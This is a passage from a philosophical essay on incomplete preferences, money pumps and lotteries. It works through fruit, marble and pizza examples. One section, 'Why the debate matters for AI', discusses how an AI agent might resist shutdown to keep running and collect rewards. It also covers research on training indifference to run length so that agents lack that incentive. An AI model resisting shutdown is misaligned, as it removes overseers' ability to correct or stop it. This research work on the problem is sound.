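To see why, we reason backwards from the last offer. She may take either option in that offer, since she can't rank them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with a salak less a coin, which is worse than the salak she can have now, and can't get her anything better than that salak. So she must take the salak. Knowing this, she sees the second offer as a choice between a durian less two coins and a salak, and may again choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost her two coins instead of one and can't get her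 anything she prefers to a durian less one coin, so she must pay a coin for a durian she already owns.

Besides separability and the ban on paying for what one could have kept, the argument needs these premises:

- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- The rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
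- If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
- If preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational everywhere.

Under the last premise, it doesn't matter how unlikely Ana is to meet such a stallholder. A lot depends on whether the argument succeeds, because Gustafsson later uses completeness to defend transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence.

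### Remembering what one has turned down

The main reply is that Ana can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) proposes this as a general policy. If Ana swaps the durian for the salak, she then won't pay a coin to swap back, so she keeps the salak. She is still free to keep the durian at the start.

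The policy also protects her from the four offers. If she refuses the salak, she won't later take a salak less a coin, so refusing is no longer a risk. If she refuses to pay one coin, she won't later pay two. She can foresee from the start that refusing will leave her with either a free durian or a salak. She prefers a free durian to a durian less a coin, and she doesn't prefer a durian less a coin to a salak, so she has no reason to pay.

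Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose Ana turned down a durian, and the policy now stops her from taking a durian minus one coin. This would go against her preferences only if she liked the remaining option even less, such as a durian minus two coins. But then everything she could get by turning down the durian would have been worse than the durian, and since she knew that, she would not have turned it down.

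The assumption about knowledge is essential. If Ana swaps her durian for a salak that turns out to be rotten, and the stallholder then unexpectedly offers her the durian back for a coin, the policy requires her to keep the rotten salak. Thornley would blame such a loss on what she didn't know rather than on her preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves more general results for a similar rule. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable by her current preferences, and picks one that was not worse than any plan available earlier. Petersen takes the standard of acceptability from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. Bradley's standard removes any option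 worse than another on the menu, and then any option tied with one already removed. In a transitive ranking like Ana's, that leaves exactly the maximal options.

According to Petersen, an agent who meets Bradley's condition can't be forced into a sure loss when she knows the outcome of each choice, even if she never looks ahead. The four offers force a loss only on someone who also accepts Gustafsson's rule of precaution. To rule out permitted losses as well, the agent needs Petersen's rule. This rule works for agents who make a new plan at every step and for agents who predict their own later choices. Petersen extends the result for agents who predict their later choices to cases with uncertain outcomes.

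### Should the past matter?

Suppose a friend with the same preferences as Ana receives a salak as a gift. The stallholder offers each of them a durian in return for a salak and a coin. Both face the same choice, but the friend is permitted to accept and Ana is not, because she gave up a durian to get her salak. Gustafsson considers that durian a sunk cost, which should no longer affect what Ana does.

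Gustafsson considers a rule much like Thornley's, under which agents stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He accepts that the rule would block the argument if rationality required people to follow it. The objection is that abandoning the plan doesn't seem irrational. If Ana pays the coin, she isn't giving up anything she prefers to the durian she gets.

This is a good objection to the view that Ana *must* follow the rule, but a weak one to the view that she *may*. Considering sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to pass up something better, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Ana passes up nothing better by keeping the salak. If both options are permissible, she can choose between them however she likes, and remembering what she gave up is more useful than tossing a coin.

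This also casts doubt on precaution. Suppose Ana is certain that she would keep the salak. Gustafsson's premises still imply that she must not swap the durian for it, merely because she would later be permitted to make a choice that leaves her worse off. Gustafsson answers that the argument assumes nothing about her beliefs, so her certainty can't weaken it. But if the premises rule out a swap she knows to be harmless, at least one of them is probably false. The false premise is most likely separability, at least for agents who have no preference between their remaining options.

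### Will she come to act as if her ordering were total?

Another objection is that the rule closes the gaps in Ana's ordering in practice. Once she has given up the durian, she will always choose the salak over a durian less a coin, just like someone who prefers the salak. After enough refusals, her choices might be indistinguishable from those of an agent with a total ordering.

The rule decides between two unranked options only if Ana has turned down something she prefers to one of them. Of her original five fruits, she ranks only the bruised apple below another available option. If she turns down a crisp apple, she won't take the bruised one later, so she will act as if she ranked it below the durian and the salak. That one refusal settles two of her seven unranked pairs. Further refusals can't settle the other five, because she doesn't prefer any available option to any fruit in those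 pairs.

Better offers could restrict her later choices further. If she turns down a durian with a coin, she won't take a plain durian afterwards, and will act as if she ranked it below the salak and all three apples. But she can still take either of two unranked options if neither is worse than anything she has refused. In the discussion below *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), Thornley says that an agent's preferences would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

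Petersen reaches a stronger conclusion by considering only options that were worth choosing at the outset, which excludes a bruised apple if a crisp one was also on the table. Petersen finds that the rule does not complete the ordering at all if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually unranked options permanently limits how much of the ordering the rule completes.

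Petersen also warns against confusing what an agent does with what it was permitted to do. A mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference between the two.

Ana's choices can reveal her gap even while she follows the rule. She can swap a durian for a salak, swap back for free, and then refuse to trade the durian for a salak plus a coin, which rules out a tie.

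### The committee that strikes a deal

Four years before the post with Lorell, Wentworth defended incomplete preferences with a different model. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. Ana's committee would have one member who loves custardy food and one who loves crisp food. The money pump would never work on this committee, because the first member would veto swapping the durian for the salak.

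But vetoes can also make the committee miss a gain. Suppose Ana could swap her durian for a salak, and then the salak for a durian plus a coin. Both members prefer that result to what she has now, but a veto blocks the first swap.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that committee members would therefore strike deals, and that these deals would complete the committee's ordering. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

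| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank either against anchovy. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree to drop both vetoes, but this might be unfair to one of them if some offers are more common than others.

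Suppose that over 100 evenings, John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy on 20, and have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni on 80. If they both drop their vetoes, David does worse than before. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, John gives up his veto, and a random draw at the start gives David a one-in-four chance of having to give up his. On average, they still have 80 anchovy pizzas, and pepperoni replaces the 20 mushroom pizzas.

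| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| Random deal, on average | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

They argue that such a deal is possible whenever an option is unranked against two others, one of which is better than the other. The sweetening test checks for this pattern. If the pattern never occurs, a single utility function can describe the committee's trades. They conclude that committees with gaps in their preferences have a reason to become utility maximisers.

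They offer this as an intuitive sketch and acknowledge its limits. The members must agree on how likely each offer is. If a trade the deal relies on has no chance of being offered, the gain disappears. The members also seem oddly inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

Thornley replies that vetoing is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, and a short-sighted one. Under an alternative that Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a series of trades if another would end in something at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If an agent following this rule foresees that trading away the plain durian would let it get the durian with a coin, it will make the trade without needing to complete its preferences. If it doesn't foresee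 this, it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan for the future without knowing which offers it will bring. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain offers as lotteries. If Ana trades her durian for a salak and has an even chance of later being offered a durian with a coin in exchange for the salak, she gets a lottery between the salak and the durian with a coin. Assuming she would accept the offer, that lottery is worth about 0.63 under her first function and 0.53 under her second. A plain durian is worth 0.90 and 0.20, so the lottery and the plain durian are unranked, and neither choice is a mistake.

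This defends Ana's single choice, but Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more persuasive for an agent that can plan over many choices. If John and David apply the Caprice Rule to all 100 evenings at once, the rule itself forbids them to keep both vetoes, because the random deal is better for both. A single utility maximiser could also have made the choices in that deal. If we give David's utilities two thirds of the weight and John's one third, anchovy and pepperoni are each worth 7/3 and mushroom 4/3. An agent with those values would always trade mushroom for anchovy and would be indifferent to trading anchovy for pepperoni.

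More generally, suppose an agent can randomise over a finite set of plans and chooses one that no other plan improves on for one member without harming another. The chosen plan then maximises some weighted average of the members' utilities. A far-sighted agent with gaps may therefore *behave* as if it had a total ordering. But its preferences don't determine the weights, and before it settled on a plan, it had no preference between a plan that favours John and one that favours David.

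### Why the debate matters for AI

Some AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently advanced agent will maximise a single utility function, because it would otherwise waste resources. Thornley objects that the theorems they cite don't show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about losses. Thornley has also proposed using preference gaps to make AI systems safer, since an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time has no reason to resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose randomly between long and short runs, while collecting as many coins as they could in whichever run they got. The agents came close to doing both perfectly. Thorstad objects that they would choose just as randomly if the long run offered vastly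 more coins, so the method sacrifices too much performance. Some of that sacrifice is hard to avoid, because an agent that wanted the extra coins would have a reason to keep itself running. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, agree that AI assistants should allow for gaps in people's preferences, but would prevent resistance by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent might also close the gaps that were keeping it safe.

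### Gaps that experience would close

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the answer. Someone who has never thought about durian and salak may therefore have a complete ordering. This doesn't help Ana, who has compared them and still can't rank them. Even if the gap in her ordering is temporary, she can lose her coin as easily as someone with a permanent gap if the stallholder makes both offers within a minute.

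The case is different if she learns something between the offers. Suppose the salak comes with a free slice to taste, which will show her whether the first or second utility function is hers. If it is the first, she will pay a coin to get her durian back, since a durian less a coin is worth 0.85 to her and the salak only 0.30. She has paid that coin to find out whether she likes salak, though to an onlooker she seems to have fallen for the money pump. If the second function had been hers, she would have kept a salak worth 0.80 in place of a durian worth 0.20.

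Thornley's simple policy would forbid her to take the durian back, because a durian minus a coin is worse than the durian she gave up. The proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences doesn't cover this case, because tasting the salak changes her ranking. She does better by comparing whole plans. Keeping the durian is worth 0.90 or 0.20, depending on her tastes, while swapping, tasting and then choosing is worth 0.85 or 0.80. Neither plan is better under both functions, so she may try the salak.

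A total ordering would protect Ana from the stallholder, even if it were arbitrary. If she permanently ranked durian above salak, nobody could trade her into a sure loss, but she would also turn down the swap that might have shown her she prefers salak. Ranking the fruits by their average value to her would also protect her and still give her a reason to taste the salak, but she would need exact probabilities for her own tastes.

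## Do partial orderings conflict with plausible principles about risk?

If Ana ranks options by agreement between her two utility functions, she prefers an even chance of the durian or the salak to a crisp apple, although she prefers neither fruit to the apple. If that preference is irrational, it counts against partial orderings, or at least against the usual way of modelling them.

### Marbles and matchsticks

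In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes a similar pattern in someone who knows her options well. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both. She would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she can't rank either of two other trades against keeping what she has. One would give her four matchsticks for two marbles, and the other four marbles for two matchsticks. Adding a fifth matchstick to the first trade doesn't help her decide, so she doesn't consider the original trade and keeping what she has equally good.

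Now suppose a fair coin decides which trade takes place.

| Coin | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

Mira values matchsticks and marbles linearly, at least in small numbers, so a tenth marble means about as much to her as a fourth. She also neither likes nor dislikes gambling in itself. It seems natural, then, for her to treat the toss as equal to its average result, a gain of one matchstick and one marble. She would gladly accept that gain as a gift, so she should prefer the toss to what she has.

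Lederman opposes this with a principle called Negative Dominance, which allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Keeping what she has is a lottery with one prize, and Mira prefers neither trade to it, so by this principle she shouldn't prefer the toss. If we offered her a choice between the two trades and no trade, she would have no preference among the three. If we then replaced that offer with a choice between no trade and a coin toss between the two trades, it would be strange for the choice to become easy, since the toss can only give her a trade she could have chosen before.

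Negative Dominance is hard to dispute when the ordering is total. If Mira ranks every pair of prizes and prefers none in lottery A to any in lottery B, then for her even the worst prize in B is at least as good as the best prize in A, so she should not prefer A to B.

One could answer that Mira shouldn't treat the toss between the trades as equal to its average. A toss between gaining four of each and losing two of each has the same average, one matchstick and one marble, but it gives her a chance of something she clearly wants, whereas the toss between the trades always takes away some of one thing. However, Lederman shows that weaker assumptions lead to the same conflict.

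### From a four-sided die to the conflict

The derivation uses two principles:

- *Unidimensional Expectations.* If the prizes of a lottery differ only in the amount of one good, someone who values that good linearly and is neutral about risk is indifferent between the lottery and its average result.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions doesn't change how they compare.

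Unidimensional Expectations is close to a definition of what it means to value marbles linearly and be neutral about risk. Independence lets us replace part of a lottery with something equally good without changing how good the whole lottery is. The argument then has five steps:

1. A toss for gaining or losing four matchsticks has an average of zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same is true of a toss for gaining or losing four marbles.
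2. A roll of a four-sided die can combine these tosses, giving an equal chance of each of the four results. By Independence, she is indifferent between this roll and what she has.
3. We now improve two of the results. When she loses four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks. She prefers the improved roll to the original one, and therefore to what she has.
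4. Two results of the improved roll now give her four marbles and differ only in matchsticks, with an average loss of two. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of these results is as good as the trade of two matchsticks for four marbles. Likewise, an even chance of the other two results is as good as the trade of two marbles for four matchsticks.
5. By Independence, we can replace each pair of results with the matching trade. This turns the improved roll into the toss between the trades, so Mira must prefer that toss to what she has.

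The table shows each version of the roll, with the change in matchsticks first and the change in marbles second.

| Die | Original roll | Improved roll | After replacing each pair with its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +4, 0 | +4, 0 | +4, −2 |
| Two | −4, 0 | −4, +4 | −2, +4 |
| Three | 0, +4 | 0, +4 | −2, +4 |
| Four | 0, −4 | +4, −4 | +4, −2 |

Mira must therefore prefer the toss without preferring either of its prizes, which Negative Dominance forbids.

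The conflict can arise even if Mira isn't neutral about risk. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that it also arises for people who get less out of each additional marble or dislike risking their marbles, as long as they satisfy Independence. It also arises for people who accept some trades. Mira could accept any trade that gives her more than three of one thing for each one she loses of the other and still be unable to rank the two trades on offer.

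The conflict depends on the shape of the gap in Mira's ranking. She can't rank either trade against what she has, but she can rank the point halfway between them, which is a free marble and a free matchstick. She could avoid the conflict by ranking one of the trades. But if she treats marbles and matchsticks alike, she has no reason to rank one trade and not the other.

### Two unfamiliar fruits

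Ana's ticket has the same structure as Mira's toss. The table shows how much she gains or loses by giving up a crisp apple under each of her utility functions.

| What she gets for the apple | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Durian | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| Salak | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Even chance of each | +0.20 | +0.10 |

Each fruit is a gain by one utility function and a loss by the other, but the even chance is a gain by both, so Ana violates Negative Dominance. Ranking lotteries by agreement between expected utilities already guarantees Independence, so we can show this violation without the die.

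Ana's violation depends on what she knows about her tastes, because she no longer prefers the ticket if she might dislike both fruits. Lederman proves that, with a large enough set of utility functions, an agent can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance by giving up Unidimensional Expectations. So Ana might avoid the conflict when she knows only the fruits' names, but face it once she learns that people who dislike durian tend to love salak.

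The conflict disappears if she has a precise probability π that the first function is hers, because the value of the ticket then lies between the values of the two fruits. The durian is better than the apple when π is above about 29 per cent, and the salak is better than the apple when π is below 80 per cent, so at least one fruit is better than the apple whatever π is.

A rough probability isn't enough to remove the conflict. If Ana can say only that π is between 10 and 90 per cent, she can't rank either fruit against the apple, but she prefers the ticket to the apple because it is worth between 0.51 and 0.59. Narrowing the range to between 40 and 60 per cent makes both fruits better than the apple, but the conflict returns if the alternative is a pear worth 0.53 by both functions. The durian is then worth between 0.48 and 0.62 and the salak between 0.50 and 0.60, so she can't rank either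 against the pear. She prefers the ticket to the pear because the ticket is worth at least 0.54.

### Giving up Negative Dominance

If we keep Independence, we can still represent partial orderings with sets of utility functions. Mira then has to prefer the toss because of some feature of the gamble as a whole, not because of anything she might win. Lederman calls this a "fetish", adapting a charge that Schoenfield made against people who insist on following expected value. Lederman doesn't think the fetish is necessarily bad, but asks why a rational person would have to have it.

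Exchange rates may explain this. Suppose a marble is worth r matchsticks to Mira. Getting four matchsticks for two marbles gains her 4 − 2r matchsticks' worth, which is positive if r is below 2. Getting four marbles for two matchsticks gains her 4r − 2, which is positive if r is above ½. Whatever r is, at least one of the trades is good for her, and the toss gains her 1 + r on average.

If there is a correct exchange rate but it is vague, the toss can be definitely better than what she has even though neither trade is. Lederman suggests an explanation along these lines for people who think that value is complete but that it is sometimes indeterminate which option is better. This explanation doesn't help people who think that no exchange rate is correct, as many defenders of incomplete preferences do.

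Levi's rule would also make Mira's preference less strange. If both trades are on offer, the rule doesn't let her keep what she has, because at every exchange rate, one trade or the other is better than keeping it, so it's unsurprising that she should take a toss between them. Lederman finds this implausible, since the rule lets her keep what she has when only one of the trades is on offer.

### Giving up Independence

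Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance. In this theory, a lottery is as good as its average result if the agent can rank all its prizes against one another. Mira should therefore accept a toss between gaining four of each thing and losing two of each, but the theory doesn't require her to accept the toss between the trades. Under this theory, Ana could value a ticket for a crisp or a bruised apple by its average result, but not a ticket for a durian or a salak.

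The theory also includes Stochastic Dominance, which requires the agent to prefer a lottery to any lottery it stochastically dominates. Roughly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every standard and a higher chance of reaching some standard. Lederman proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance for a version of Mira who can't rank any trade of one good for the other.

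Stochastic Dominance requires Ana to take the sweetened box in the opaque sweetening puzzle, because it gives the same chance of each fruit as the other box, plus a coin. Negative Dominance allows this, since a durian with a coin is better than a plain durian. Someone can therefore take the sweetened box and still hold that Mira needn't want the toss.

Supporters of Competitiveness, the principle that lets Ana take either box, must also let Mira turn down the toss. But Lederman points out that their principle conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without Independence. Suppose one coin settles two gambles:

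| Coin | Matchstick gamble | Marble gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Lose four matchsticks | Lose two marbles |
| Tails | Gain four matchsticks | Gain four marbles |

The matchstick gamble is worth nothing on average, while the marble gamble is worth one marble, so Mira should prefer the marble gamble. But she may be unable to rank the two results however the coin lands. On heads, if she chooses the marble gamble, she keeps four matchsticks but loses two marbles, the same difference she couldn't rank before. On tails, she gains four marbles instead of four matchsticks. Competitiveness therefore permits her to choose either gamble. This is a serious problem for the principle, because each gamble involves only one good and is easy to value by itself.

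The main weakness of Lederman's theory is that it doesn't explain why Independence fails. In the version used in the consistency proof, two claims in the derivation are false: that the original die roll is as good as what Mira has, and that the improved roll is as good as the toss between the trades. People who reject Independence usually do so because they think it is reasonable to care about security, which can change when lotteries are mixed. But they generally allow people to be neutral about risk, as Mira is, and under Lederman's theory even she would violate Independence. Lederman also couldn't find a simple formula for the theory's utilities, so the theory is harder to use than a set of utility functions.

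### Accepting completeness

An agent with a total ordering can satisfy all three principles. Lederman thinks the puzzle should make us somewhat more confident that rational preferences are complete, but doesn't consider it strong evidence. Suppose Mira knows that each trade is neither better nor worse for her than what she has, nor exactly as good, and that nothing else is at stake. She could reasonably ask why she should form a preference anyway.

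Lederman adds that comparing lotteries may be harder than comparing their prizes. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, but have trouble telling which of two casino bets is. That trouble doesn't make us doubt our ranking of the bundles. So puzzles about lotteries may be weak evidence about whether every pair of outcomes has a ranking.

This is a better defence of gaps in value than of gaps in preference. Ana has to choose between tickets as well as fruits, and it is fair to expect her attitudes to tickets and fruits to be consistent. But she may have no evidence for the precise probabilities she would need to complete her ordering.

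### Two people's prospects

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in value itself. The argument doesn't use Independence or require goods that come in measurable amounts.

Suppose Patricia could live as an artist or as a banker, and neither life would be better for her than the other, even if one came with an extra $1,000 in salary. The same is true of Quentin. A coin toss will decide which lives they lead, in one of two ways.

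| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Patricia is an artist, Quentin a banker | Patricia is a banker, Quentin an artist |
| Matched | Both are artists, and Patricia earns $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of each life, but in the matched lottery Patricia earns more if she becomes an artist. Her prospects are therefore better, and Quentin's are the same. Under a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, if everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries, then one is better if it gives somebody a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one. This principle implies that the matched lottery is better overall.

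Negative Dominance instead implies that the matched lottery is not better, because no matched outcome is better than any mixed one. Without the extra salary, the outcome in which both are artists differs from each mixed outcome only in one person's life, and that person's two possible lives are unranked. The outcomes therefore seem unranked too, and $1,000 is too little to change that. The same reasoning applies to the outcome in which both are bankers.

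The argument needs three further assumptions:

- Lotteries with this structure are among the things we can compare.
- If two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are unranked for that person, then the outcomes are unranked overall.
- If an outcome is unranked against two others, it stays unranked against both after some small improvement or some small worsening of one person's life.

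People who value equality may challenge the second assumption because they think it better for both people to have the same kind of life. But Tarsney and colleagues can reply by giving the extra salary to someone in the mixed lottery instead. Personal Good then favours the mixed lottery, while a preference for equality does not make its outcomes look any better than before.

The argument applies to much more than careers. One of the "lives" could be non-existence, so the argument also applies to views on which adding a person to the world can leave the new outcome unranked against the old one. Some philosophers hold such views about lives that are only slightly good. If we replace Patricia and Quentin with two groups of people, the argument also covers gaps in the ranking that come from, for example, weighing total welfare against equality. This extension assumes that some ways of distributing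 lives within a group are unranked whatever happens to everyone else.

If the argument succeeds and all outcomes can be ranked, so can most lotteries over them. Tarsney and colleagues prove this by adding transitivity, Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that any large enough group of people could realise an outcome of any given value. Their proof covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes whose probabilities are rational numbers. The extra assumptions make this part of the case weaker than the argument about lives and outcomes.

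### Replies

Someone who wants to keep the gaps can reject Personal Good. Ralf Bader, a philosopher who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would do so. Some egalitarians already reject it. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either one unit of welfare each or nothing. A second toss gives the winner slightly more than one unit and the loser nothing. Personal Good favours the second toss because it improves both people's prospects, but an egalitarian may prefer the first because it guarantees equality. One could also doubt that a lottery is ever good *for* someone, since people benefit only from how their lives actually go. These objections would apply even if every life could be ranked, so believing in gaps gives no special reason to accept them.

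Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the more natural reply. They note that the rule for evaluating risky prospects in Johan Gustafsson's 2020 theory of population ethics violates Negative Dominance but satisfies Personal Good. The theory allows gaps in the value of outcomes, although Gustafsson later gave a money-pump argument against gaps in preferences.

The two principles also conflict in cases that involve no gaps. Suppose a happy life counts as +1, an unhappy one as −1, and the value of an outcome is the total. In the first possible outcome, one unhappy person exists. In the second, that person is happy, but two more people exist and are unhappy. In the third, those three are happy, but four more people exist and are unhappy, and so on without end. The total is always −1. But if each outcome is two thirds as likely as the one before, each possible person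 is twice as likely to be happy as unhappy.

If we swap happiness and unhappiness throughout, the total is always +1, but everyone is twice as likely to be unhappy. By Personal Good, the original lottery is better, even though all its outcomes are worse than every outcome of the new one. So at least one of the principles must fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. This doesn't refute either principle in finite cases, but it makes giving one up easier to accept.

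Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker version of Negative Dominance. It requires only that, on every acceptable way of filling the gaps, some prize of the better lottery ranks above some prize of the other, though not necessarily the same prize each time. In their example, if we rank the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the outcome with two artists beats both mixed outcomes. If we rank the banker's life higher, the outcome with two bankers beats them. The matched lottery therefore satisfies the weaker version, and so does Mira's toss, since at any exchange rate one of the trades is good for her.

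### Gaps that experience may close

Both arguments are about people who already know their options. Lederman stresses that Mira isn't failing to notice what she really wants, and that more thought wouldn't help her. Tarsney and colleagues ask us to set aside Patricia's uncertainties and imagine both lives in full detail. In Sen's terms, both arguments concern assertive incompleteness.

Their case for Negative Dominance also depends on this knowledge. They consider someone who knows which outcomes are better than which others and whose preferences match these facts. If she doesn't prefer any prize of one lottery to any prize of another, she has no reason that requires her to choose the first lottery. Ana doesn't know these facts. If one of her two utility functions will turn out to be hers, then one of the unfamiliar fruits is better for her than the apple, but she can't tell which. The ticket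 gives her an even chance of getting that fruit. Her preference for the ticket is reasonable because she would gain 0.5 or 0.4 if she got that fruit and lose only 0.1 or 0.2 if she didn't.

Her present preferences still violate Negative Dominance, but that only makes it a poor principle for people who don't yet know what they like. The weaker version allows her preference, because each utility function ranks one of the two fruits above the apple. She can therefore keep both Independence and the gaps in her preferences until she has tasted the fruit.

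Even if the argument about Patricia and Quentin succeeded, it wouldn't fill the gaps in Ana's preference ordering, because it wouldn't show which fruit is better for her.

Ana can't use this defence if she has tasted both fruits many times and still can't weigh richness against sharpness. In that case, neither utility function will turn out to be right, and there may be no fact about which fruit is better for her than the apple. If she still prefers the ticket, she has to explain why, just as Mira does.
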